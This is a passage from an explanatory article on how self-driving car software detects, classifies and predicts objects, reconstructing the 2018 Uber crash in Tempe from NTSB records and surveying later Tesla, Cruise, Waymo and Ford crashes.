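# How self-driving cars misclassify pedestrians and overlook hazards they have no category for

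## How driving software sorts objects, and what the category decides

In a self-driving car, a computer does the steering, accelerating and braking. People use the term for two different products. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, with or without a human on board to supervise. Driver assistance also steers or brakes, but a human driver is still responsible for watching the road. One example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it computes that a collision is imminent. Both products rely on software that finds the objects around the car and sorts them into categories such as vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle.

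Even when every sensor works, a self-driving car can detect an object in time to stop and still hit it if the software assigns the wrong category, discards the object, or treats it as harmless. The best documented case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Its software had tracked her for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. A wrong category can cause a crash because nearly every later step in the software depends on the category.

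### From sensor signal to detection

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensing collects raw signals. Perception turns them into a list of objects, each with a position and an expected movement. Planning computes a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls this sequence the classical pipeline.

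In a hypothetical case, a man is wheeling a rubbish bin across a two-lane street at night, well away from any crosswalk. A car 60 metres away is approaching at 30 mph, or about 13 metres a second, so it will reach him in about four and a half seconds.

Cameras record colour and texture, so software can use their images to read street signs and tell a red light from a green one. The images also hold most of the detail that separates a man with a bin from a signpost. Darkness, glare, heavy rain, fog and dust degrade them, and a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light and returns a cloud of 3D points. It supplies its own light, so it works at night, and it captures shape well. But it can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and its points spread out with distance, so a person far away may show up as only a few points. Radar times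 reflected radio waves instead. It measures speed well and works in weather that a camera can't see through, but its returns are sparse and noisy and carry little information about shape. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a system that, because of this noise, filters radar returns to remove noise and outliers before doing anything else with them.

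Many developers fit all three sensors because each has different weak points. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the combination as essential for driving at scale without a human. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its account of what each sensor contributes is uncontroversial.

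The sensors also reach different distances. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually full list of the sensors on the Uber test car. The car had a single roof lidar with a range of a little over 100 metres in all directions, eleven cameras, and eight radars that alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65. On a car like that, which sensor first detects an object depends on the object's distance and angle. The man with the bin, at 60 metres, is within range of all three types.

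The next step is detection, in which the software registers that something is present at a given place, before or while assigning it a category. A detector is usually a neural network trained on many labelled examples. For each object, it outputs a box giving its position and size, a class, and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the signal matches that class. The developers fix the list of classes in advance. Uber's list had vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, plus "other" for anything unknown. Such a list is unlikely to have an entry for a man with a refuse bin, so how the software classifies him depends on which known category he resembles most.

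Fusion combines data from different sensors, and developers do it at different stages. In late fusion, each sensor type produces its own detections and the software then combines them. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses this method. Other designs merge camera and lidar data inside the network, before it has detected any objects. Late fusion needs a rule for resolving disagreements, such as when the radar detection classifies the man as "vehicle" and the lidar detection classifies him as "other". Uber's software prioritized some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones.

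### Tracks, thresholds and the fear of braking for nothing

Each detection captures an object at one moment. To work out whether a pedestrian is moving, how fast and in which direction, the software links successive detections into a record called a track. A common method for estimating this motion is the Kalman filter, which predicts the object's current position from its last known motion, compares the prediction with the new detection, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference.

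An object's class already affects how the software tracks it. The public documentation for Autoware, a widely used open-source driving platform, includes details that companies keep private. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has separate motion models for cars, pedestrians, bicycles and unknown objects. It also has class-specific limits on how far an object may have moved, or how large it may be, for a new detection to join an existing track. The tracker estimates a speed for unknown objects too, but by default it sends later stages the object's position without that speed.

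Most driving software ignores detections that score below a confidence threshold, and developers often set a separate threshold for each class of object. One tracking package on ROS Index, a catalogue of open-source robotics software, has a setting of 0.40 for cars and 0.001 for people.

Tracking software usually has to confirm a new track as well. The tracker sold by the engineering-software company MathWorks treats a track as a physical object only after confirming it, and deletes a track that goes too many updates without a matching detection, according to MathWorks' *trackerJPDA System object*. Confirmation usually requires several consistent detections or a high enough computed probability that the object exists. Autoware's tracker likewise withholds tentative, lower-confidence tracks by default.

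Requiring three detections in a row can filter out brief noise with little delay. If noise produces a false detection at a given spot in one frame out of a hundred, and the frames are independent, three in a row will happen there once in a million. At ten frames a second, the third detection arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres in that time. But real noise is not independent, because a reflection or a cloud of steam can persist for many frames. The count may also have to start over several times for a real object whose detections flicker.

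Developers want to prevent false alarms, which are reports of hazards that do not exist. When a car brakes for one, drivers call it phantom braking, and if the braking is hard, the car behind may not stop in time. A system that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so if it braked hard on one bad frame in 36,000, it would do so about once an hour. Every threshold that suppresses false alarms also suppresses some real objects, so developers have to choose how many missed objects to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

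Filters of this kind appear throughout driving software. Autoware's tracker merges unknown objects into a fast-moving neighbour to avoid false detections, presumably because a stray cluster of points beside a moving car is usually part of the car. Uber's software had a filter at the final stage. After computing that a crash was imminent, it suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they would cause.

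### The class as an instruction

After tracking an object, the software predicts where it will go in the next few seconds. The object's class can change this prediction. Two cars can measure the same man at the same spot and speed but predict very different paths for him, because one has labelled him "pedestrian" and the other "bicycle".

*Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses a different map for each type of road user. For a vehicle, the map connects lanes only in the legal driving direction. For a cyclist, it adds the same lanes in reverse, since cyclists often ignore the direction of a lane or do not have to follow it. For a pedestrian, it is a star of possible directions centred on the person's position. These maps help when the label is right because they rule out a great deal of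 unlikely movement, but a wrong label can lead the model to rule out the movement actually taking place.

The table below shows the rules in two real systems. The Autoware column draws on a 2024 version of Autoware's *map_based_prediction* and on the tracker's default settings.

| Class | Uber's test system, 2018 (NTSB) | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a lane | Continues with the traffic in that lane | Follows the road; goes straight if its heading does not fit the lane |
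| Bicycle | In a travel lane, can have the same goal as a vehicle there | Near a crosswalk, gains an extra path across it |
| Pedestrian | Has no set goal away from a crosswalk; a crossing path is possible if the class persists | Goes straight at constant speed; near a crosswalk, gains an extra path across it |
| Other or unknown | Stays where it is | Arrives from the tracker without a speed |

Under the rules in the Uber column, if the software classifies the man with the bin as a vehicle or a bicycle in the far lane, it predicts that he will continue along that lane, parallel to the car and no danger to it. If it classifies him as "other", it treats him as standing still in the far lane. It can predict that he will cross in front of the car only if it classifies him as a pedestrian and keeps that label from one moment to the next.

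Changing an object's label caused further harm in that system, because prediction then ignored the object's earlier positions. Autoware's tracker addresses this problem by running its pedestrian and bicycle models on the same object at the same time, so a switch between those two labels does not break the track.

The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's intended path, using the class again. In Autoware's stopping module, an object counts as an obstacle only if its type is on a list and it lies within a set sideways distance of the car's path; unknown objects have a separate distance. The module that adjusts the car's speed to other traffic is stricter about objects outside the car's path. According to Autoware's documentation, the object's type must again be on the list, and its most probable predicted path must also collide with the car's. A wrong class can therefore cause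 the planner to ignore an object, either because the type isn't listed or because the path predicted for it doesn't collide with the car's.

In Autoware, an object's label determines which part of the software will deal with it, and under what conditions. By default, the *Road User Stop* module, which stops the car for people on the road, responds to pedestrians and bicycles but not to motorcycles or unknown objects. The general stopping module can still react to an unknown object in the car's way.

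Braking is the last step after detection, and if the planner starts it late, the car has to brake hard. According to Autoware, its stopping module cancels a planned stop when the required deceleration exceeds a set limit, because the module was not designed for emergency braking. A delay of a second or two in classifying an object can leave the car too close to it for an ordinary stop.

### Four ways to fail

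The chain can lose a real hazard in four distinct ways. The man with the bin can illustrate all of them.

- *Missed*: there is no detection. He wears dark clothes in front of a dark hedge, and his radar return disappears in the stronger return of a parked van.
- *Misclassified*: there is a detection with the wrong class. The bin's flat side dominates the lidar points, the label is "vehicle", and the software predicts that he will continue along the lane.
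- *Discarded*: there is a detection, and the software drops or ignores it. The class is "pedestrian", which is correct, but the score is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.40.
- *Judged harmless*: the software keeps the object and does not treat it as something to avoid. It has a stable track of an unknown object in the next lane, holds it to be stationary, and drives on at full speed.

One failure often causes another. When the software mislabels a pedestrian, it predicts the wrong path for them, so the planner treats them as harmless and doesn't slow the car. The failures still need different remedies. Better sensors may help with an object the software missed, but not with one it detected and then discarded because of a threshold.

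Unfamiliar objects are especially prone to the first two failures. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting What Matters* that a detector may either miss an object outside its training categories or assign it a familiar class with an overconfident score. The overconfident score is worse, because a confidence threshold will not catch it. They propose training the detector to label objects harmful or harmless instead of naming them. The detector then no longer depends on names, but its harm labels can also be wrong. In their first version, an object counts as harmful if it overlaps a zone ahead of the car, whose shape depends on the car's speed and steering angle. A man one step outside the zone and walking towards it would still count as harmless.

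### When one network learns the whole task

The software described so far is modular, meaning that separate programs pass results to one another. Engineers like this design because they can read what passes between the modules. According to Stratil and colleagues, however, detection errors carry over into tracking and prediction, and useful context is lost at each boundary. Once the software has reduced the man to a box with a label and a speed, later modules have no record that he was leaning forward and pushing.

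The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train one system to turn sensor data into a driving path or into steering and pedal commands, and adjust all of it together based on how well it drives. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA as other companies taking this approach.

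The strictest form of end-to-end driving needs no categories, because it turns a camera image into a steering command without having to identify or classify objects along the way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that most influential recent systems work quite differently. Many keep structured intermediate steps, such as maps of occupied space or internal representations of individual objects, and some keep safety filters. UniAD, a research system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, still has detection, tracking, prediction and planning, but its designers trained the earlier steps to serve the plan. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that other systems learn object detection as a side task to make the network more robust and easier to interpret.

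Waymo's current design is a hybrid of this sort. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that its engineers can train end to end but that still outputs explicit objects, their attributes and road elements. A separate layer checks each path the model proposes. Waymo has also added a vision-language model, which relates images to text, for rare scenes. The company gives the example of a vehicle burning beside a physically clear lane, where an obstacle detector alone would find nothing in the way. Waymo concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control.

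It is disputed whether the hybrid is safer than a purer end-to-end system. Waymo is a party to the dispute, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in an Axios interview (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Guan and colleagues, who survey the research literature and do not sell cars, are more cautious. They hold that claims of architectural progress are hard to interpret until developers test their systems on consistent benchmarks.

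Every design keeps sensing, control and some form of planning. Most also keep detection and prediction, though often as parts of one network with no fixed boundary between them. Designs are less likely to keep an explicit track of each object. Stratil and colleagues describe networks that carry an object's history in their internal state without giving it an identity, which lets them keep several possibilities open but leaves no record that a human can read. The class may remain as an output, as a training aid, or only as a pattern the network has learned from its examples. A network of the strictest kind could brake for the man with the bin without labelling him. If it failed to brake, an engineer would have no list of objects to consult, and would find it much harder to tell whether the network had missed him or had registered him and driven on.

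## The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. She was 49 and died at the scene. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. An automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had been driving the Volvo for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

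The road was dry and lit, nothing blocked the view between the car and Herzberg, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. But she was crossing 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross where she did, although a brick pattern in the ground looked like a footpath.

The NTSB built a timeline from Uber's logs and a playback of sensor data that Uber prepared. Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's factory-installed recorders. They had only Uber's data on how the system classified the pedestrian and predicted her path, because Volvo's collision-avoidance features were off during the trip and recorded nothing. Uber seems unlikely to have doctored the data, because they are so damaging to the company.

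In the table, "static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. The "left lane" is the lane beside the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Detected her for the first time and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | Treated her as a new object with no history |
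| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Dropped her history because the class had changed |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane | Kept going; at 3.6 planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Dropped her history again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept going |
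| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer past her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Found that the steering plan no longer worked; registered an emergency; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

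The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly by 0.2 seconds before the impact, but it was slowing for the turn, not in response to Herzberg.

Lidar first detected her at roughly 100 metres, close to the limit of its range. The driving system's forward camera shows her only from about two seconds before impact, so for most of the approach the software probably classified her by the shape of her lidar point cloud, which was sparse at first. The NTSB does not explain why that cloud resembled a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

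### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

Herzberg was walking from left to right across the car's path. Judging by the lane widths, she covered about nine metres sideways between the first detection and the impact, at a brisk walk. The software located her repeatedly, but it predicted either that she would stand still or that she would travel with the traffic, never that she would walk across the road.

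The predictions that she would stand still came mostly from the software's rule of ignoring an object's earlier positions after changing its class. Each new label left the software with a single position, from which it could not calculate her speed or direction. The label "other" also led to this prediction, because the software assumed that such objects were stationary. It counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

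The software's predictions did not fit these rules neatly. It predicted a static object when the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but when the label changed to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds, it immediately gave her the goal of riding along the lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction used many factors beyond those in its table, so these rules are probably incomplete.

The software predicted travel along the left lane because it gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane. It applied this goal whenever a label lasted long enough, which happened at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact.

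The stretch from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact is the most informative part of the log, because the software had stopped changing its label and held "bicycle" for more than a second. From 2.5 seconds it again had a history of positions to draw on, and they showed someone moving across the lane. It still predicted that she would ride up the left lane. Evidently the goal outweighed what the sensors had measured. A rule that kept her history through every relabelling might therefore not have saved her, although a history going back to 5.2 seconds would have shown much more sideways movement than the roughly one second of history the software had.

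At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's label back to "other" and treated her as a stationary object partly inside the car's lane. It planned to pass her on the right, which would have been reasonable if she had been standing still. But she was walking to the right, into the space the car would use, and within 0.3 seconds the plan had failed. The software then predicted that she was a bicycle riding ahead along the car's lane. This was also wrong about her direction, but it put her in the car's way, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

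The system detected the pedestrian but misclassified her, and did not treat her as a hazard while gentle braking could still have prevented the crash. The log contains no evidence that a confidence threshold filtered out her detection.

### The last moment to brake

The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity (0.71 g). It also limited how quickly braking could increase, a rate engineers call jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). It defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding these limits. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

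These limits determine when the system had to start braking to stop in time. The figures in this paragraph and the next are calculated from the NTSB's data and are not findings of the investigation. At 44.6 mph, the car was moving at 19.9 m/s. If it could brake at 7 m/s² instantly, it would stop in 19.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. With the jerk limit, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car covers almost 26 metres and slows by only 4.9 m/s. It then needs another 16 metres to stop from the remaining 15 m/s, for a total of about 42 metres. At its original speed, the car covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds.

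To stop within its own limits, the system therefore had to start braking no later than about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software classified her as a bicycle in the next lane. It detected the emergency 0.9 seconds later, with about 22 metres left. Even if full braking at 0.92 g had begun instantly, the car would have needed around 21 metres, so in practice it could no longer stop in time.

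The system then suppressed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had added against false alarms, without alerting the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software calculated whether its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake that hard. If not, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake at the maximum just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. At Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a small communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

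The car was already too close to stop, so it probably would have hit her even without the suppression, but the suppression removed the chance of hitting her at a lower speed. By simple arithmetic, if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds under the limits then in force, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Under that limit, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, at which a pedestrian is far more likely to survive. The slow build-up of braking therefore mattered at least as much as the lost second.

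The NTSB accepted that suppression, which pauses a planned manoeuvre, can be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because this left the operator as the only protection in an emergency.

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber and Volvo had arranged for these to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. They said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize one braking command over another. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

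### Could the software recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

A simpler explanation of the crash, widely circulated, is that the software could not "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk". NBC Boston reported this wording, quoting an unnamed document from the investigation. If that is right, the software could not have labelled a pedestrian correctly on that stretch of road, however good the sensor data.

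The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document used in preparing the final report, states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats the sentence almost unchanged. Both add that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

But according to both documents, the software could also predict a path for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It gave them no explicit goal and relied on their observed speed and direction, provided it continually detected and classified them as pedestrians. That condition would be pointless if the software could use the pedestrian class only at crosswalks. The NTSB also wrote in its analysis that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. In that passage, it attributed the missing label to the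 difficulty of identifying objects and did not mention crosswalks.

Uber's repairs support the same conclusion. The company changed path prediction so that a pedestrian detected outside a crosswalk could be assigned the goal of crossing the road. The published list of changes does not mention lifting a ban on the label. This is weaker evidence than the rule itself, because the new software also contained changes that the list does not describe.

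According to one sentence in the NTSB's automation report, the system neither classified her correctly nor predicted her goal correctly because there was no crosswalk. That explanation fits the design rules well for the missing goal but conflicts with them for the failure to classify her. The next sentences also state that the system first classified her as "other", whereas the table in the same document begins with "vehicle". The passage is therefore weak evidence that the lack of a crosswalk caused both failures.

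The wording NBC Boston quoted appears in neither the automation report nor the final report. Its author may have known something those reports leave out, so a hard restriction on the label can't be ruled out entirely. The record does establish that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that it had no goal of crossing midblock to assign to her even if it had. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only after holding the right label for some time.

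The two explanations call for different fixes. If a rule stopped the software from labelling anyone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian, an engineer could quickly remove it. If the classifier failed to recognize a woman walking beside a bicycle, a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would not have helped her, because the software never classified her as one. The evidence favours the second explanation, which is more worrying because any classifier can be unsure how to label a person with a bicycle, while a hand-written crosswalk rule is peculiar to one company.

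### Rerunning the crash

Two companies simulated the crash with different software, and both reported much better outcomes.

Volvo modelled what its factory-fitted system would have done. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the dashcam video. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the simulated system detected that she was on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

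Braking at 1.4 seconds could be enough, even though Uber's system needed to start at 2.1, because the car didn't have to stop. In the successful variations, slowing down delayed its arrival long enough for the pedestrian to walk clear of its path, so the result depends on her exact speed and angle. Volvo's brakes presumably also built up faster than Uber's software allowed, though the published summary gives no figure.

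The main weakness of the simulation is that Volvo assumed ideal sensor operation. It shows what Volvo's braking logic would do with perfect information about a person crossing a dark road, but in Tempe that information was hard to get. Uber's forward camera, a different device from Volvo's, recorded her only from about two seconds before impact, so the simulated warning at 2.5 seconds may be optimistic. Braking at 1.4 seconds is easier to believe. Speed is another source of doubt, because Volvo's pedestrian function was designed to avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling very slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds.

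Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology and found that it avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). From this evidence, the NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

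Uber simulated the crash using a repaired version of its software from September 2018. This version kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency and would brake hard even when that could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber reported that the software detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, it predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough for an ordinary controlled stop.

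According to the NTSB's automation report, Uber fed the recorded sensor data from the crash into the new software. That is a better test than one with ideal sensors, because the software had to work with the same sparse and awkward signals as before. The result is also good evidence that the original sensors had captured enough information for a correct classification at 88 metres. But Uber's engineers had spent months studying this crash, and success on a known case is weak evidence that the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber also ran the test itself and reported the result to investigators.

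The test also can't show which changes made the difference, because the September version contained all the repairs along with other changes that nobody has itemized. Its most important improvement was recognizing her as a pedestrian, and none of the listed repairs would obviously produce that. The improved label must have come from something else, perhaps changes in how the software combined data from its sensors.

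Neither simulation measured false alarms, which should become more common without the one-second suppression. Uber told investigators that it had seen no increase. But when it resumed public testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs much less distance to stop, so its software can wait longer before deciding that a hazard is real. The absence of phantom braking there is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph in Tempe.

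### The operator and the company

The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed first the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme for the whole journey. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it.

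An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. A few nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague standing by the median in dark clothes with a bicycle, and could see her from 194 metres away. Drivers tend not to scan beyond their lane in a curve, and the car had left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. Allowing for this, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

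That estimate looks conservative. Investigators seem to have counted back from the impact the full 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop at 0.92 g. (This matches the 2.1 seconds calculated above for Uber's software only by coincidence.) But a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed, so full braking could have begun a little over one second before impact and still stopped the car short of the pedestrian. Allowing for the time a driver needs to react and press the pedal, the operator had perhaps a second more than the official figure, though she looked up too late on either calculation.

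The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to address automation complacency. Investigators traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency occurs when people monitoring a machine that rarely fails stop watching it closely, and it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

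Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the Tempe crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors reviewing recordings caught 18 other operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department.

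The official statement ends by naming Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of self-driving car testing as further factors. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

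The probable cause does not name the software's misclassification. Investigators held that any system under development will make such errors, and that a company testing one on public roads has to plan for them. They faulted Uber for failing to manage a limitation it should have anticipated. Operators told them that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's own training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them. Yet the software Uber was testing had no goal for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

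The operator's distraction and the software's error therefore both help explain the crash. Uber's emergency design left the hardest cases to the operator without alerting her when they arose. Her distraction explains why nobody caught the error but doesn't explain the error itself, which occurred several seconds before she looked up.

### One crash as evidence

The Tempe crash is worth studying mainly because investigators published what the driving software computed several times a second before the death, which they seldom do. According to the log, the car detected the pedestrian at more than 100 metres and kept detecting her for over five seconds, with no reported sensor fault, but took no useful action. The crash is therefore evidence that better sensors alone will not solve the problem.

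The crash is poor evidence of how often the software misclassified pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. These figures don't include the times the software mislabeled a pedestrian but no crash followed because the person was not in the way or an operator took over. The NTSB published no count of those, so we can't tell whether Herzberg's case was a rare combination of circumstances or a routine error that usually went unnoticed.

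We can't tell from the log which rule was to blame, either. Someone would have to rerun the recorded sensor data with only one change, keeping her history, to see whether that would have been enough. They would then have to test the goals, the jerk limit and the suppression separately in the same way. Neither company reported such a test. The rules also may not apply to other cars, because they belonged to one version of one developer's prototype, and Uber had rewritten most of them by the end of the year.

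## Other investigated crashes and recalls

Official investigations of other crashes, most of them later than the Uber test car's in Tempe, show that software from Tesla, Cruise, Waymo and Ford has also missed hazards in plain view. The public records of these crashes are less detailed than those of Uber's and seldom show what the software computed from moment to moment, so some of the diagnoses in this table are only probable.

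| Crash | What the car hit | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | A truck's trailer crossing the road | Missed |
| Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | A truck's trailer crossing the road | Discarded, after patchy detection by the camera |
| San Francisco, 2023 (Cruise) | A pedestrian whom another car had just hit | Judged harmless, then lost from tracking; the impact itself misclassified |
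| San Antonio, 2024 (Ford) | A stationary car | Unknown |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford) | A stationary car | Missed until 0.4 seconds before impact, then discarded |
| Phoenix, 2024 (Waymo) | A utility pole | Judged harmless |

### Why a car at highway speed may ignore a stationary one

Ford's BlueCruise is a driver-assistance system that steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. On certain mapped highways, it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered away. The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

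Two functions could have slowed the cars: adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, and automatic emergency braking, which runs separately in the background.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control doesn't slow down for a stationary vehicle even if it has detected one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, puts the limit at 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. The limit therefore applies to a car that broke down before the Ford came within range, but not to one that brakes to a halt in front of it.

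This rule exists largely because of how radar works. Radar easily picks out moving traffic by its speed. But to a car travelling at 70 mph, everything stationary ahead approaches at 70 mph, including road signs, bridges and broken-down cars. The software can't tell these apart by speed, so it has to rely on the exact direction of the radar return and on the camera, both of which become less reliable with distance.

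At higher speeds, the software has to decide while an obstacle is farther away. A car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph, but almost 190 metres from 75 mph. Ford told the NTSB that its software is more likely to pick the wrong target at such distances, and that it feared phantom braking if the software mistook signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles. Ford said its balance between false detections and unnecessary braking was consistent with the rest of the industry.

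Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off for vehicles and works up to the car's top speed. The software combines camera and radar data, gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5, and brakes only at 5. Collision warnings have no confidence threshold, presumably because a needless chime does less harm than needless hard braking.

This threshold seems to have ruled out emergency braking in conditions like those of the two crashes. Ford representatives told investigators that they would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed, in darkness and with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The owner's manual warns that the system may have trouble with vehicles without tail lights at night. It doesn't specifically list stationary vehicles as a limitation of emergency braking, or mention the 65 mph rule in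 the cruise control.

### Philadelphia: a car detected too late

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. Investigators estimated that the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit, and she was probably using her phone.

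One of the car's computers stored five readings a second for the last two seconds before the crash. It recorded only the "lead vehicle", the one the software identified as ahead in the Ford's lane.

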